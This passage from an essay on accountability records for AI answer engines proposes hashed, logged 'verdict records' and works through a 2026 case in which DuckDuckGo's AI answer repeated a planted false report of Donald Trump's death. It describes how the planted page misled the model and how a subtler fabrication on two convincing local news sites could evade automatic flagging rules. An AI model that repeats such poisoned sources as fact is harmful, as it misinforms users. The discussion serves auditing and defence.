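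Giving only auditors access would protect the records better, but everyone else would have to rely on the auditors' conclusions, as DigiNotar's customers did. It would also exclude the volunteers and competitors who have found many of the certificate authorities' mistakes.

If the operator published only a hash of the record, with a random number added as for private answers, an attacker would learn almost nothing. The operator could hash each field separately, combine the hashes and put the result in a public log. Later it could disclose the sources and prove that they belonged to the original record while keeping the queries secret. An operator could still refuse to disclose anything, so a platform would have to treat a refusal as a failure to account for the verdict.

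These measures work better together. Users could see the sources and reasons immediately, and a hash of the whole record would go into the log at the same time. Auditors could open any record from the day it was created, and the public could see its stored pages and version details a month later. The hash is the most important part, because it prevents the operator from secretly improving the record during that month.

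### The rabies answer with a verdict record

DuckDuckGo's false answer about Donald Trump's death shows how much is missing without a record. Here is what became public:

| Field | Public information |
|---|---|
| Claim | "when did trump die of rabies" |
| Queries | None |
| Sources | Links to WKNA49 and ABC News |
| Model and instructions | Several possible models |
| Output | A screenshot |
| Confidence | None |
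| Time | Between 7 June and 25 June 2026 |

Reports differ on which sources the answer used. Tom's Guide wrote that it had drawn on Reddit, while the AI Incident Database lists only the two linked pages. Stored copies of the sources would show whether the model had read the forum's jokes directly or only the article based on them, and DuckDuckGo would need a different fix in each case.

Dellinger names five models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use, but does not identify the one that wrote the answer. With the version field, engineers could have given all five the same two pages and found out whether one was unusually easy to mislead.

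The database dates the incident to 25 June, when the press reported it. The planted article had appeared on 7 June, so by then users could have been receiving the false answer for up to 18 days. The time field would show when the false answers began.

An auditor who read answers at random might not have found it sooner. If 100 people had received the answer and the auditor checked one answer in 1,000, the auditor would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Automatic rules would work much faster. One could flag any answer that cites a page that doesn't name the person in question, and citing the ABC report would have triggered it. Another could flag a famous person's death if only one site reports it. Either rule would have flagged the first false answer within seconds, and an auditor could have opened the record the same day. The auditor would have seen a question that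 assumed the death, an absurd article, an irrelevant article and, if the verifier had looked for other coverage, a search that found none.

The record would not show who planted the article, because it starts when the verifier reads the page. It also might not help DuckDuckGo reach the people it had misinformed. DuckDuckGo promises on its help pages that Search Assist generates answers anonymously, so a record consistent with that promise would contain no accounts to notify.

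A less ridiculous story could also get past the automatic rules. Suppose somebody invented the death of a county official and published it on two convincing local news sites. Both sites would name the official and report the death, and the lack of national coverage would seem normal. The record would be complete and its signature valid, and an auditor would probably have to call the county to learn that the official was alive.
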